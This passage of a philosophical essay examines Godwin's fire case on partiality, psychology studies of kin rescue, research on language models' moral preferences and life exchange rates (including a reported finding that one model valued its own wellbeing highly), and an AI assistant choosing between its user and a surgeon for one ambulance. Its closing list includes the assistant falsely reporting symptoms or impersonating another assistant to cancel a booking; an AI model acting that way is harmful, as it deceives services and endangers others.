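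Barry thought that Godwin's kind of theory extends to all of life the impartiality that we normally expect only of judges and officials. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a professor with five children sits on a hiring committee. She should be impartial between the candidates, judging them on merit, and also between her children, but she should distribute care to her children without regard to merit. Godwin chooses whom to rescue on merit, as the professor should choose whom to hire.

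He was therefore useful to his opponents. Lamb cites Barry's remark that opponents of utilitarianism would have needed to invent Godwin if he had never lived. Critics could refute Godwin and believe they had refuted impartiality in general, although most modern impartialists require impartiality only at the level of rules. The encyclopedia calls theories like Godwin's "strict" impartialism for this reason. The label fits the Godwin of 1793 better than the Godwin of 1801, who wanted parents to act from love and asked for impartiality mainly in judging the results.

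Barry's approach probably permits the rescuer to save his mother, depending on how we test the rules. He favoured T. M. Scanlon's test, under which a rule is acceptable if no one could reasonably reject it. A rule that forbade people to save their own mothers would demand something terrible of every child, while a reader who never got to read *Telemachus* would have a much smaller complaint. Fénelon's complaint against a rule that allowed the son to save his mother would be as serious as the mother's against a rule that forbade it, since either of them would die if not rescued. Since these two complaints are equal, it seems reasonable to let the son's bond with his mother decide.

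The economist John Harsanyi used a different test, in which we choose rules as though we had an equal chance of being anyone affected. On the invented figures given earlier, saving Fénelon produces 1,250 units of happiness and saving the servant produces 90. Someone who might be any of the 2,000 readers would want a rule that saved Fénelon, unless the rule seriously damaged families. This is nearly the calculation Godwin made in 1801. So moving from acts to rules doesn't by itself justify saving the mother. We also have to decide whether many small benefits can add up to more than a life, and Barry's distinction doesn't help us decide that.

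### The defence of Godwin

Singer and colleagues, who found little new in the modern debate, defended Godwin in 1995 against several of these critics, including Williams and Stocker.

Impartialists have a good case about ordinary family life. Godwin argued that a father should attend to his own child because he best understands its wants. The argument reappears in Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century and in Frank Jackson in 1991. Jackson compares a morally serious person to a police officer at a football match. The police may protect the crowd best if each officer watches one section instead of roaming in search of the worst trouble. The officer doesn't think that the people in that section matter more than anyone else. On this view, an impartialist can accept nearly everything that parents do for their children, and can want them to do it from love.

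But the officer should leave the section if something much worse is happening elsewhere on the ground. The fire in the palace is that kind of emergency. An impartialist who follows Godwin must still say that the rescuer ought to save Fénelon if this does more good after counting the damage to the filial habit. The mother's relationship to the rescuer is not in itself a reason to save her. As the encyclopedia's earlier entry notes, the drawback of such theories is that a loving act may be excusable under them but is still wrong.

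Impartialists can also sound cold, even when they are explaining why they approve of what a person does. Peter Railton, whose 1984 article Singer and colleagues discuss, imagines a devoted husband, John. When a friend praises him, John explains that he knows his wife's needs better than anyone else does, so he is especially well placed to help her. His wife is hurt. John's reason is almost exactly the one Godwin gave for looking after one's own child. Railton answers, as Godwin did, that a good impartialist may act from love without thinking about the general good at the time. John would then no longer have the thought that hurt his wife, but she might still object that the theory gives the wrong reason for valuing his devotion.

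Critics on the other side think the concession to family life is too comfortable. Susan Wolf argued in 1982 that the happiness we add to our own circle is "pathetically small" compared with what we could do for the sick and the starving. Godwin's 1801 claim that a person can seldom do anything useful for distant strangers is much less true now. Peter Singer himself argued in 1972 that people in rich countries can prevent deaths abroad by donating money. If he is right, a well-off parent chooses between their family's interests and a stranger's life every time they spend money, not only in rare emergencies like a fire at an archbishop's palace. Jackson's officer would then hardly ever have a good reason to stay in one section.

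Charlotte Perkins Gilman's story "The Unnatural Mother", which Singer and colleagues cite, gives impartialists a better example than Fénelon. A woman sees that a dam is about to burst and runs to warn the people below instead of going first to her own baby. Her neighbours condemn her, but most readers are meant to side with her, and many do. Their sympathy is a problem for anyone who thinks that a parent's duty has no limit. But the villagers would have died without the warning, so the story shows only that saving enough strangers' lives can outweigh a family tie. It doesn't show that the value of a book like Fénelon's can.

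Singer and colleagues are right that Godwin had already found the best impartialist answers to Williams and Stocker. But neither Godwin nor Parr worked out the idea that a son might have a reason to save his mother that nobody else in the crowd shares and that doesn't depend on whether his affection benefits the public. Parr came close when he called other virtues "equally obligatory", but then went back to arguing about the public good. On a relationship-based view, the son can be right to save his mother because of their relationship, whereas Godwin could only excuse him or calculate that the rescue served the public good.

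### Whether gratitude survives

Gratitude is a more specific reason for saving a parent, since it refers to what she has done and not merely to who she is. Godwin argued that parents are not moved by benevolence towards a child who doesn't yet exist, and that a benefactor would be just as virtuous if someone else had received the benefit.

The point about a child who doesn't yet exist holds only for the decision to have one. A mother who sits up with a sick three-year-old is helping a child who already exists when she could have gone to bed, and she makes such choices for years. Godwin is right that nobody owes a parent much for merely being born, but nearly everything people are grateful to their parents for comes after birth.

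Godwin's argument about virtue confuses gratitude with admiration. Suppose that Anne lends William ten pounds when he is in trouble, and Ben lends ten pounds to someone else in equal trouble. Anne and Ben are equally generous, so William should admire them equally, but he owes the ten pounds to Anne. Likewise, of all the people who admire a devoted mother, only the person she brought up can thank her for it.

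Godwin might reply that William should repay Anne because lending and repaying do good in general. He took this view of promises. But most people think that the past matters in itself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who has two sons, Bill and Phil, and has promised Phil an heirloom. Tossing a coin to decide which son gets it would be impartial but wrong, because of the promise. Anyone who accepts that a past promise gives Phil a claim can't dismiss gratitude simply because it concerns the past.

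A harder objection is that children, unlike borrowers, never agreed to the arrangement. Lange calls this the voluntarist objection, and one reply he describes is to accept that some duties arise without consent. That seems right for modest duties. A grown man who refuses to visit the dying mother who brought him up with love has failed her, even though he never agreed to any duty. It is less clear that an unrequested kindness, however great, can oblige him to make an enormous sacrifice.

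In the fire, William may lose nothing by saving his mother, since he can save either person at the same risk. The loss falls on Fénelon and his readers, who owe her nothing because they received none of her care. Gratitude is therefore a good reason for William to choose his mother when the two rescues would do about equal good. It is a much less convincing reason to let many other people die, because people should generally repay their debts with their own money.

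Gratitude does not always favour the same person as kinship. If Fénelon had paid for William's education and Jane had abandoned him at birth, gratitude would favour Fénelon. Gratitude also can't explain why a mother should save her baby first, since the baby has done nothing for her. Godwin put wives, mothers and benefactors in a single sentence, as though one argument could refute all their claims. A benefactor has a claim because of what he did, a wife because of the life the couple chose to share, and a baby because it depends on its parents. Someone could agree with Godwin about one of these claims and reject his view of the others.

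## Experiments on whom people and language models would save

Godwin and Parr both made testable claims about people. Godwin wrote in 1793 that few of us would hesitate between Fénelon and his servant, and in 1801 that few people would severely blame a son who saved his father. Parr thought that anyone who tries hard to love the whole species loses their attachment to their family. Psychologists now have plenty of evidence about whom people say they would rescue and which rescuers they admire, but much less about how impartial people treat their own families, which is what worried Parr.

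### Who gets out of the house

*Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism* (Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama, 1994) gave people a choice similar to the one Godwin's rescuer faces. According to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota, American and Japanese participants chose which of three people they would help, either in a house fire or with a trivial favour such as picking up items at a store.

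The researchers were testing the biologist W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection. Hamilton argued in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when

*r* × *B* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the relative's reproduction, *C* is the cost to the helper's own, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a parent, a child or a full sibling, *r* is one half, and for a cousin it is one eighth.

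When lives were at stake, participants favoured close relatives over distant ones, the young over the old, the healthy over the sick and the wealthy over the poor. When they were only doing a favour, they gave kinship less weight and preferred to help the sick and the poor. The preference for saving the wealthy would therefore have put Godwin's servant at a disadvantage in the fire, regardless of Fénelon's writings.

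Hamilton's theory also gives weaker support for saving the rescuer's mother than one might expect. Participants favoured women who could still have children over women past the menopause, and the mother of a grown rescuer may well be past it. Any special claim she has is therefore better defended on grounds other than biology.

Korchmaros and Kenny found in 2001 and 2006 that emotional closeness explains at least part of the link between relatedness and willingness to help. It may explain much of the preference for relatives, in which case Godwin would have been about as likely to save Fanny, who was not his child, as his own daughter.

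A 2003 study by Greitemeyer, Rudolph and Weiner also offers a rough test of Godwin's argument about bad relatives. Participants more often said they would help a sibling who was to blame for being in danger than an acquaintance who was not, so kinship evidently still mattered to them when the relative was at fault.

All of this concerns what people *say* they would do. In *Kinship and altruism* (2007), Madsen, Tunney and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had relied on correlations or had asked participants to make only imaginary or negligible sacrifices. In their own experiment, participants did an uncomfortable physical exercise to earn a reward for a relative, and kept it up for longer when the relative was a close one. The discomfort was real, though far milder than the danger in Godwin's fire case. There is also some evidence from real emergencies. Form and Nosow (1958) and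 Kaniasty and Norris (1995) described how even professional emergency workers go to their own relatives first in a natural disaster.

But in the house-fire scenarios, participants who saved a brother were not giving up a large benefit to the public. The results therefore can't show how much public good people would sacrifice for a relative, the amount on which the fire case depends for anyone who allows some partiality. They show that kinship counts for a great deal when little else is at stake, which Godwin never doubted.

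### Blame for choosing the stranger

Godwin was more interested in what onlookers should think of the rescuer. *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) reports five online studies on this question, with a total of about 1,400 Americans after exclusions. Participants read short stories about helpers and rated how morally good each helper was.

In one story, John notices someone moving into a flat down the hall. In some versions the new tenant is a stranger, and in others she is a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In the versions with a choice, both women are moving in and John helps only one of them. In still other versions, he stays at home and plays video games.

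In the fifth study, half the participants read stories like John's, and half read about people whose jobs require them to be impartial. One was Debbie, a professor who has to decide whether to meet a student she doesn't know or her cousin's daughter. These are the average ratings from that study, on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good):

| What the helper did | Stranger, ordinary setting | Relative, ordinary setting | Stranger, impartial job | Relative, impartial job |
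|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person in need | 6.22 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Helped this person instead of the other | 4.56 | 5.33 | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Failed to help the only person in need | 3.81 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

In ordinary settings, participants in all five studies preferred a person who helped a relative, such as a cousin, to one who helped a stranger when both needed help. The preference reversed when the helper had a job that required impartiality. People may therefore judge Brutus, who was a magistrate, by a different standard from a private person who runs into a burning palace.

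Participants still rated the helper who chose the stranger 4.56, above the midpoint of 4. They thought less of him but did not think him bad. Cottingham's "moral leper" is a much harsher verdict, though he was discussing a child in a fire, a far more serious case than the one participants judged, which involved a cousin's furniture.

In their fourth study, McManus and colleagues asked whether the helper had violated or fulfilled an obligation, on a scale from 1 (violated) to 9 (fulfilled), with 5 meaning neither. Choosing the relative scored 6.27 and choosing the stranger 5.20. So participants did think in terms of duties, as Lange says most people do, but on average they did not think that the man who chose the stranger had broken a duty. Parr suspected that philanthropy was often an excuse for doing nothing, but people seem able to distinguish someone who neglects his cousin to help a stranger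 from someone who neglects her to play video games. In the same study, a helper who chose a stranger over a relative scored 5.80 for moral goodness, while someone who simply failed to help a relative scored 4.28.

Godwin could accept nearly all of this. The stranger gains no more from John's help than the cousin does, so helping either serves the general good about equally, and in 1801 Godwin allowed the value of family affection to settle such cases. To test his view, the researchers would have had to make the stranger's need far greater, or make the stranger the future author of a book like *Telemachus*. They chose distant relatives so that participants would not assume that John owed his cousin for past favours. They expect larger effects for close family, and they warn that people in other countries might judge differently.

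### Better presidents, worse spouses

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) used stories in which helping strangers would do more good than helping a relative, a difference that McManus and colleagues left out. In one, an engineer named Janet can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or helping to rebuild houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. In another, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can pay for mosquito nets in poor countries or get her grandson's car fixed.

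Most of the 192 participants in the first study thought the woman should help her family, though the majority was larger for the money (81 per cent) than for the weekend (55 per cent). They then rated a woman who had chosen one way or the other, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Helped the family member | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
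| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good president | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the two women equally moral. They would rather befriend or marry the one who helped her family, but would rather have as president the one who helped strangers. The preference about friends and spouses appeared again in the second and third studies, which had 953 and 485 participants. The preference about presidents is less certain, since it appeared again in the second study but not in the third.

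Two of the studies also tested whether participants' opinions of a partner affected how they treated that partner in games. In the second study, each participant could send up to 30 cents to a partner, knowing that the researchers would double it and that the partner could send some back. Participants sent about 18.5 cents on average whether the partner had sided with the family or with the strangers. In the third study, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. 71 per cent cooperated with the partner who favoured strangers and 72 per cent with the one who favoured family. So people who call an impartial person a worse friend still trust that person with small sums. This makes sense because the partner is also a stranger, and no relative's interests are at stake in the game.

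The impartial partners in these two studies also explained their choice, saying that more happiness for more people was "more important than any duties" to the mother or grandson. Participants may have disliked this explanation as much as the choice itself. No partner in these studies spoke like the son whom Godwin came to admire in 1801, who loves his father and would leave him only for a very large public good.

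### Do impartial people neglect their families?

These results show that a milder form of Parr's suspicion is common. People expect a woman who puts strangers first to be less loyal, and a worse friend and wife, than one who puts her family first, though they still rate her above the midpoint on all three. But they are predicting her behaviour from a few sentences about her, whereas Parr claimed that the philanthropist's affections really do weaken and don't fully recover. The studies by Burnstein, McManus and Everett didn't test that claim, which would require following people for years, before and after they took up impartial beliefs, and asking their parents, spouses and children how they had behaved.

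The nearest evidence points mildly against Parr's idea that caring about mankind weakens ordinary feeling. Everett and colleagues measured their participants' own opinions with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which includes questions on "impartial beneficence", or concern for everybody's good regardless of who they are. The scale's developers found that people who score highly on these questions tend to report more empathic concern. But these are people's descriptions of themselves, and they may not match how those people treat their family and friends. Warm people may also be more likely to become impartial, and impartiality may still make them less warm than they would otherwise have been.

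Peter Singer himself is another example. McManus and colleagues recall that he gives away 40 per cent of his income. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and he remarked that perhaps "it is different when it's your mother". This fits Godwin's answer to Parr, in which he expected daily life to pull the philanthropist down from his high standard. But Singer is only one person, so his case is weak evidence.

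These experiments also don't test Parr's claim that love of mankind can seldom become a passion, or his fear that it becomes a fanatical one when it does. A participant can tick a box in favour of mosquito nets without feeling strongly about them.

### What approval can show

Even if everybody admired the son who saved his father, he might still have done wrong. In the house-fire experiment, the people who favoured relatives in an emergency also favoured the wealthy over the poor, yet hardly anyone would conclude that a rescuer *ought* to save the richer of two strangers. If we reject the preference for the wealthy, we need some reason besides popularity for keeping the preference for relatives.

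Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, argue that psychology can't show that utilitarianism is correct, but can weaken some of the intuitions people use against it. They point out that people favour members of their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups by something as trivial as colour preference. A preference that arises so easily for an arbitrary group is not a very reliable guide to whose life matters more.

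But this doesn't show that family ties are arbitrary too. People's tendency to favour their own side can be unreliable and they can still be right about their mothers, just as a man who trusts everybody is sometimes right to trust someone. The impartialist also starts from something that seems obvious to him, that happiness is good no matter whose it is. Greene accepts that utilitarian reasoning needs a few general premises like this one. If psychologists can explain away the son's conviction by describing where it came from, they may be able to explain away Godwin's in the same way.

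The surveys bear on Godwin's later view in another way. He defended family affection by its effects, and one of those effects is that people trust each other. If husbands, wives and friends think less of someone who puts strangers first, then breaking the habit of affection damages their trust as well as the rescuer's own heart. Under Godwin's criterion, that loss of trust would count as a harm whether or not it is reasonable.

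### Cars and advisers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of Americans about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice a passenger or run over a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred for themselves a car that protects its passengers at all costs. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to make this sacrifice, and said they would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law.

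A self-driving car is expected to look after its passenger roughly as a son is expected to look after his mother, except that the passenger has paid. The participants approved of Godwin's rule for traffic in general but didn't want to ride in cars that followed it. The researchers noted that if self-driving cars are safer overall and people refuse to buy impartial ones, a law requiring impartiality could cause more deaths than it prevents. But the participants were again predicting their own behaviour, this time about a product that almost none of them could have bought.

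Researchers can now test the driver as well as the customer, because the driver can be a language model. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model decides whether a car should stop for a pedestrian. One model, Qwen-3, stopped for 61 per cent of female pedestrians and 92 per cent of those whose gender was not stated. It stopped for 10 per cent of those described as paralysed. GPT-4o stopped much more consistently, and most of the differences in its results were not statistically significant. Godwin and his critics could agree in condemning Qwen-3's treatment of paralysed pedestrians, because it is neither impartial nor loyal to anybody, and it brings no public benefit comparable to Fénelon's *Telemachus*.

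In four studies with 2,604 participants, published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. Participants also expected AI advisers to be utilitarian. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. An AI that recommended saving Fénelon would therefore be giving the kind of advice that many people already expect from AI and distrust.

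### Language models and other people's relatives

A language model has no mother, so researchers can only ask it about someone else's mother or tell it to imagine having one. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models with 1,296 short prompts in which someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a member of the witness's family. The models answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?"

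The models nearly always answered that reporting was right, with a median above 90 per cent for every model. They predicted that people would report far less often, especially when the culprit was close to them. The models' own decisions were closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people, though they too reported relatives somewhat less often than strangers. On this evidence they are a little like Godwin in 1793, who knew how sons feel about their fathers and thought it should make no difference, although the culprit here is guilty and Godwin's servant was not.

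*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models with people more directly. People's judgments change a great deal when, for example, someone breaks a law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many of the models changed their judgments less, or did so inconsistently. Some of the better models came closer to people's judgments when a relationship carried an obvious duty of care, as when someone intervenes in a sibling's rehabilitation.

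The answers also depend heavily on how researchers introduce the question, so the same model can be led to agree with either Godwin or Parr. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from some victims towards others. The researchers asked each question plainly and under nine ethical framings, including utilitarianism, fairness and family loyalty. In a case about sacrificing five strangers, the share of "yes" answers was 81 per cent under one framing and 13 per cent under fairness.

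A model does have a user, but there is less evidence on whether it would favour that user. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose between pairs of tasks that differed in who would benefit. The researchers fitted a score to each kind of beneficiary, and the user's score was 1.57 higher than a third party's, which means that the model would choose to help the user about 83 per cent of the time if the tasks were otherwise alike. In a version of the model trained in the experiment's antisocial condition, the gap was only 0.15, or about 54 per cent, so training can nearly remove the preference. But the model was choosing which task it would rather do, and no third party would die if it chose the user's.

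### Exchange rates between lives

Godwin thought that some lives are worth more than others, and researchers have tried to find out whether language models agree. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes many times over and fitted a utility to each outcome. For a given kind of life, such as lives saved in one country, they found that the utility of saving *N* people often followed the curve

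*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

with different values of *a* and *b* for each country. An exchange rate is then the number of lives in one country whose utility equals that of a single life in another. Suppose that *a* is 1 for both countries and that *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States. Ten American lives would then equal one Japanese life, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate that the researchers calculated for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also calculated that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

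The rates attracted most of the attention, but the logarithmic shape of the curve is just as far from Godwin's rule. On such a curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. Godwin's rule adds people up, so a hundred readers of *Telemachus* count ten times as much as ten. People don't value lives in proportion to their number either. Caviola and Greene note that saving 1,000 lives feels about the same to most people as saving 10.

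Critics soon questioned the exchange rates. One of them reworded the question and found that GPT-4o and a smaller version of it showed much weaker preferences between nationalities. A member of the original team replied that letting a model reason before it answers also brings the rates much closer to one. These changes are large for something that is supposed to be a value, and they suggest that the tenfold rate arose partly because the question was odd and the model answered it without reasoning first.

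In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They put the same choices inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and let the models reason first. The broad order of preferences stayed much the same, but the exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. If a model's answers to plain questions treated ten lives in one country as equal to one in another, a change of that size would make the rate about four or about twenty-five to one. A model may therefore rank curing a disease above winning some money fairly consistently across tasks, without being consistent about how many strangers' lives equal one other stranger's.

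*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), published by the Center for AI Safety, ranks well-known people, companies and countries by the choices of newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The questions include which of two people the model would rather work for, which it trusts more to do the right thing, and "Who do you care about more?" This comes quite close to ranking people by social worth, but the dashboard does not test which person a model would save. A model could trust an honest nurse more than a dishonest senator and still choose at random which of them to rescue from a fire.

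### From a choice to an action

When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. One question was which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The results show some consistency between the two ways of asking, but neither tests how a model would act in a real fire.

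Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences affect their work. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over numbers of lives saved by nationality, religion and species, and over political policies. The preferences were coherent, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

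Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models that produced the entries could do better work, because when the researchers simply told them how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The work got worse when the prize money would go to something plainly harmful.

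This would be strange in a person. A man who says he would save his daughter before a stranger, but works no harder when her life depends on it, either doesn't mean what he says or doesn't believe her life is at stake. The models may likewise have disregarded the sponsor's promise, or their preferences may exist only as a pattern in their answers to forced choices.

That second possibility would still be a concern for a system that allocates ambulances or hospital beds. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preference makes a model try harder, but an allocation system can favour people simply by choosing them. A bias that appears only when a model has to choose between two lives would appear every time the system made such a choice.

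## An AI that must choose between its user and a more valuable stranger

A woman who lives alone collapses with chest pain, and the AI assistant on her phone can book her the only ambulance nearby. Two streets away a surgeon has also collapsed, and his phone is sending nearby devices a request to leave the ambulance for him. According to the request, nobody else in the region can perform a certain operation, and ten of his patients will die without it. The ambulance company sends its crew to whoever books first. Its next ambulance is half an hour away, which will be too late for whoever has to wait.

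The assistant is in the position of Godwin's rescuer, with its user in place of the mother and the surgeon in place of Fénelon. The surgeon is easier to prefer than Fénelon was, because the people who depend on him would lose their lives, while Fénelon's readers would have lost only a good book. Suppose for now that the appeal is true and the two emergencies are equally urgent. If the assistant books the ambulance, its user lives and eleven other people die; otherwise, she dies and they live.

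### Four verdicts

On the view Godwin held in 1793, the assistant should leave the ambulance for the surgeon. Being the assistant's user doesn't change how much good the woman will do for other people, so for Godwin it can't change how anyone ought to treat her. He would also have thought that she ought to give up the ambulance herself, as the valet ought to die for Fénelon, so the assistant would be doing what she should have told it to do.

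Parr would probably have booked the ambulance for the user. He wanted people to perform the ordinary duties in front of them, and the assistant's is to the woman on the floor. His main complaint about universal benevolence, that it weakens love of family and friends, hardly applies to a program that may not love anyone. But his warning about the "cloke" does apply, because a company whose assistant failed to call an ambulance through a software fault could claim that the assistant had been considering the general good. Parr never explained how much harm to other people a nearer duty can justify, though, and even he might have thought eleven deaths too many.

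Godwin in 1801 would have weighed the ten extra lives against the damage to a useful disposition, which is the habit of family affection in a son and the habit of looking after users in an AI assistant. He would still have favoured the surgeon unless abandoning the user weakened that disposition enough to cause ten or more deaths. He could not have known whether this would happen without knowing how users react.

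A doctor or lawyer in the AI's place would put the user first because she would be their patient or client. The American Medical Association requires a doctor who is caring for a patient to regard responsibility to that patient as paramount. Henry Brougham went further when he defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820. He said that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client", and must save the client whatever the harm to others. Modern codes are milder, and the American Bar Association's model rules, for instance, let a lawyer reveal a client's secret to prevent a reasonably certain death.

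But doctors owe this loyalty only to their own patients. When a doctor takes charge of an emergency department, everyone in the waiting room is a patient, and the sickest come first even if the doctor has known one of the others for years. An ambulance dispatcher has a similar job. Professional duty therefore divides the work between those who speak for one patient, as the assistant does, and those who choose among all of them. It doesn't make the user more deserving of the ambulance than the surgeon. In the example nobody is choosing among the patients, because the company serves whoever books first, which is a bad way to run ambulances and causes much of the difficulty.

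### What survives without a mother

Much of the case for letting a son save his mother rests on what losing her would do to him. Scheffler's permission lets people give extra weight to their own lives and commitments, and Williams worried about moralities that take away a person's reason to go on living. It is unsettled whether AI systems have interests at all, but nobody supposes that the assistant has this much at stake in its user's survival. So if it may put its user first, it must be because it has a duty to her or because it is using a permission that belongs to her.

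Gratitude doesn't justify favoring the user either, since she has not raised the assistant or done it a kindness. She may have paid for a subscription, but the money went to the company, and a user on the free plan presumably has as good a claim to an ambulance.

Godwin's argument about bad relatives is weaker here than in the fire case. A father's cruelty may weaken or cancel his claim on his son, but a burglar who breaks his leg during a burglary is still entitled to his doctor's full attention. People design roles like the doctor's partly so that nobody has to earn help by being good. Similarly, a user may be foolish or profligate without losing her claim to the assistant's help.

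Godwin's question about the word "my" applies here almost unchanged. An impartial spectator would not count it in the woman's favour that she is the assistant's user. But the reply to Godwin also applies, because the assistant can follow a general rule that every assistant serves its own user, so the surgeon's assistant would serve the surgeon.

His point that a father is best placed to help his own child also applies to the assistant, perhaps more strongly. The assistant has a record of the woman's address, her medicines and the code for her front door, and it may be the only thing that has detected her fall. This is a good reason for assistants to attend to their own users on an ordinary day, but a weaker one in the emergency, because the ambulance crew could find the surgeon just as easily.

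### A role and a promise

The tie between assistant and user comes from the role a company designed and from what it told its customers. Suppose the company advertised emergency calling, and the woman gave up her alarm pendant because of it. When she fell, her phone showed a message that help was coming, so she stopped trying to crawl to the door. If the assistant now lets the ambulance go to the surgeon, she is worse off than if she had never had an assistant. A passer-by who had never spoken to her could make the same choice without leaving her worse off than if they had never been there.

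The promise alone would not have persuaded Godwin. In the chapter "Of Promises" in *Political Justice*, he argues that if I have promised to do something right, I ought to do it because it is right, not because I promised. If a man promises money to a good cause and finds a better one before he pays, Godwin thinks he should give the money to the better cause. Godwin also disliked promises because they bind us to decisions made when we knew less, and he called them an evil, though sometimes a necessary one.

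In the later text of the chapter, Godwin separates perfect promises, in which I declare my intention so that my neighbour can rely on it, from imperfect ones, in which my neighbour relies on my words although I didn't intend that. The advertisement for emergency calling is a perfect promise. If the company had only remarked in an interview that its assistant was good in a crisis, and a user had relied on that, the remark might have been an imperfect one. Godwin can still count the harm of disappointing people in both cases, but he weighs it like any other harm, and disappointing one user, even fatally, doesn't outweigh eleven deaths.

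The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave an example against this kind of view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought it plainly wrong to break the promise for one extra unit. He accepted that a much larger difference would justify breaking it, but didn't say how large. On his view, then, the AI should choose its user over a stranger who would do slightly more good than she would, but it is unclear whom it should choose when the difference is ten lives.

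What the company promised also matters. A taxi driver who promises to get you to the airport has not promised to drive through a crowd. Similarly, a sensible user doesn't think she has bought priority over everyone else who is ill, and the company had no right to sell it. She probably expects the assistant to do for her what she could properly do for herself if she could reach the phone.

### Whether permission passes to an agent

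Few people would blame the woman for booking the ambulance herself, even if she knew about the surgeon. Whether her assistant may book it for her depends on why we wouldn't blame her.

One explanation is that she has the kind of permission Scheffler defends. It exists to protect her from an enormous sacrifice, and an agent who refuses to act for her forces that sacrifice on her. If the permission did not apply when someone else had to act for her, a woman strong enough to reach her phone could save herself, while a weaker woman would have to die for the surgeon's patients. It is hard to see what could justify that difference.

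The other explanation is that she does wrong but is excused by her terror, which is how Godwin came to think of the son who runs to his father. Excuses do not pass so easily to someone acting on another's behalf. Criminal lawyers often draw a similar distinction. A person who helps with a justified act shares the justification, but a person who knowingly helps a madman to kill cannot plead the madman's insanity. The assistant isn't terrified, so a follower of Godwin could forgive the woman for pressing the button and still forbid her assistant to press it.

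Charles Fried, whose example of the drowning wife Williams made famous, defended lawyers by the first route. His 1976 article "The Lawyer as Friend" describes the lawyer as a special kind of friend who adopts the client's interests as his own. Since people may favour their friends, he thought, a lawyer may favour a client. Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff replied that this is an odd sort of friendship, because the client has to pay for it. Their objection matters more for assistants. If the woman has an expensive assistant that books in one second and the surgeon has a free one that takes three, she lives and the surgeon dies because she paid for a faster assistant. A permission that seemed reasonable because everybody has it would then mostly benefit people who can afford better assistants.

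The user may also want to favour her family. Suppose her daughter has collapsed, and she tells the assistant to book the ambulance for her daughter. The assistant has no tie to the daughter, but the mother has an agent-relative reason to put her first, and by giving the instruction she passes that reason on to the assistant. It would be different if the assistant had read in the user's email that she was fond of a cousin and diverted an ambulance to him without asking her, because she is allowed to favour him but doesn't have to.

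For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't give up her place in the ambulance on the ground that she gives to charity and would surely have agreed. If she is conscious and hears about the surgeon, she may tell it to let him have the ambulance, and that would be heroic. OpenAI takes a similar line in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version under which a model may help users to reflect but may not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. A user who wants to give way to surgeons could record this in advance, as people do when they register as organ donors.

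Nobody can pass on a permission they don't have. The woman may call for help before the surgeon does, but she may not have him locked in his house, so she can't authorise her assistant to lock him in.

### Leaving a stranger without help, and harming one

There are several things the assistant could do for its user, and they are not equally easy to defend:

- It could book the ambulance and describe her symptoms truthfully.
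- It could keep the booking after hearing about the surgeon.
- It could report that she has stopped breathing when she hasn't.
- If the surgeon has booked first, it could pose as his assistant and cancel.

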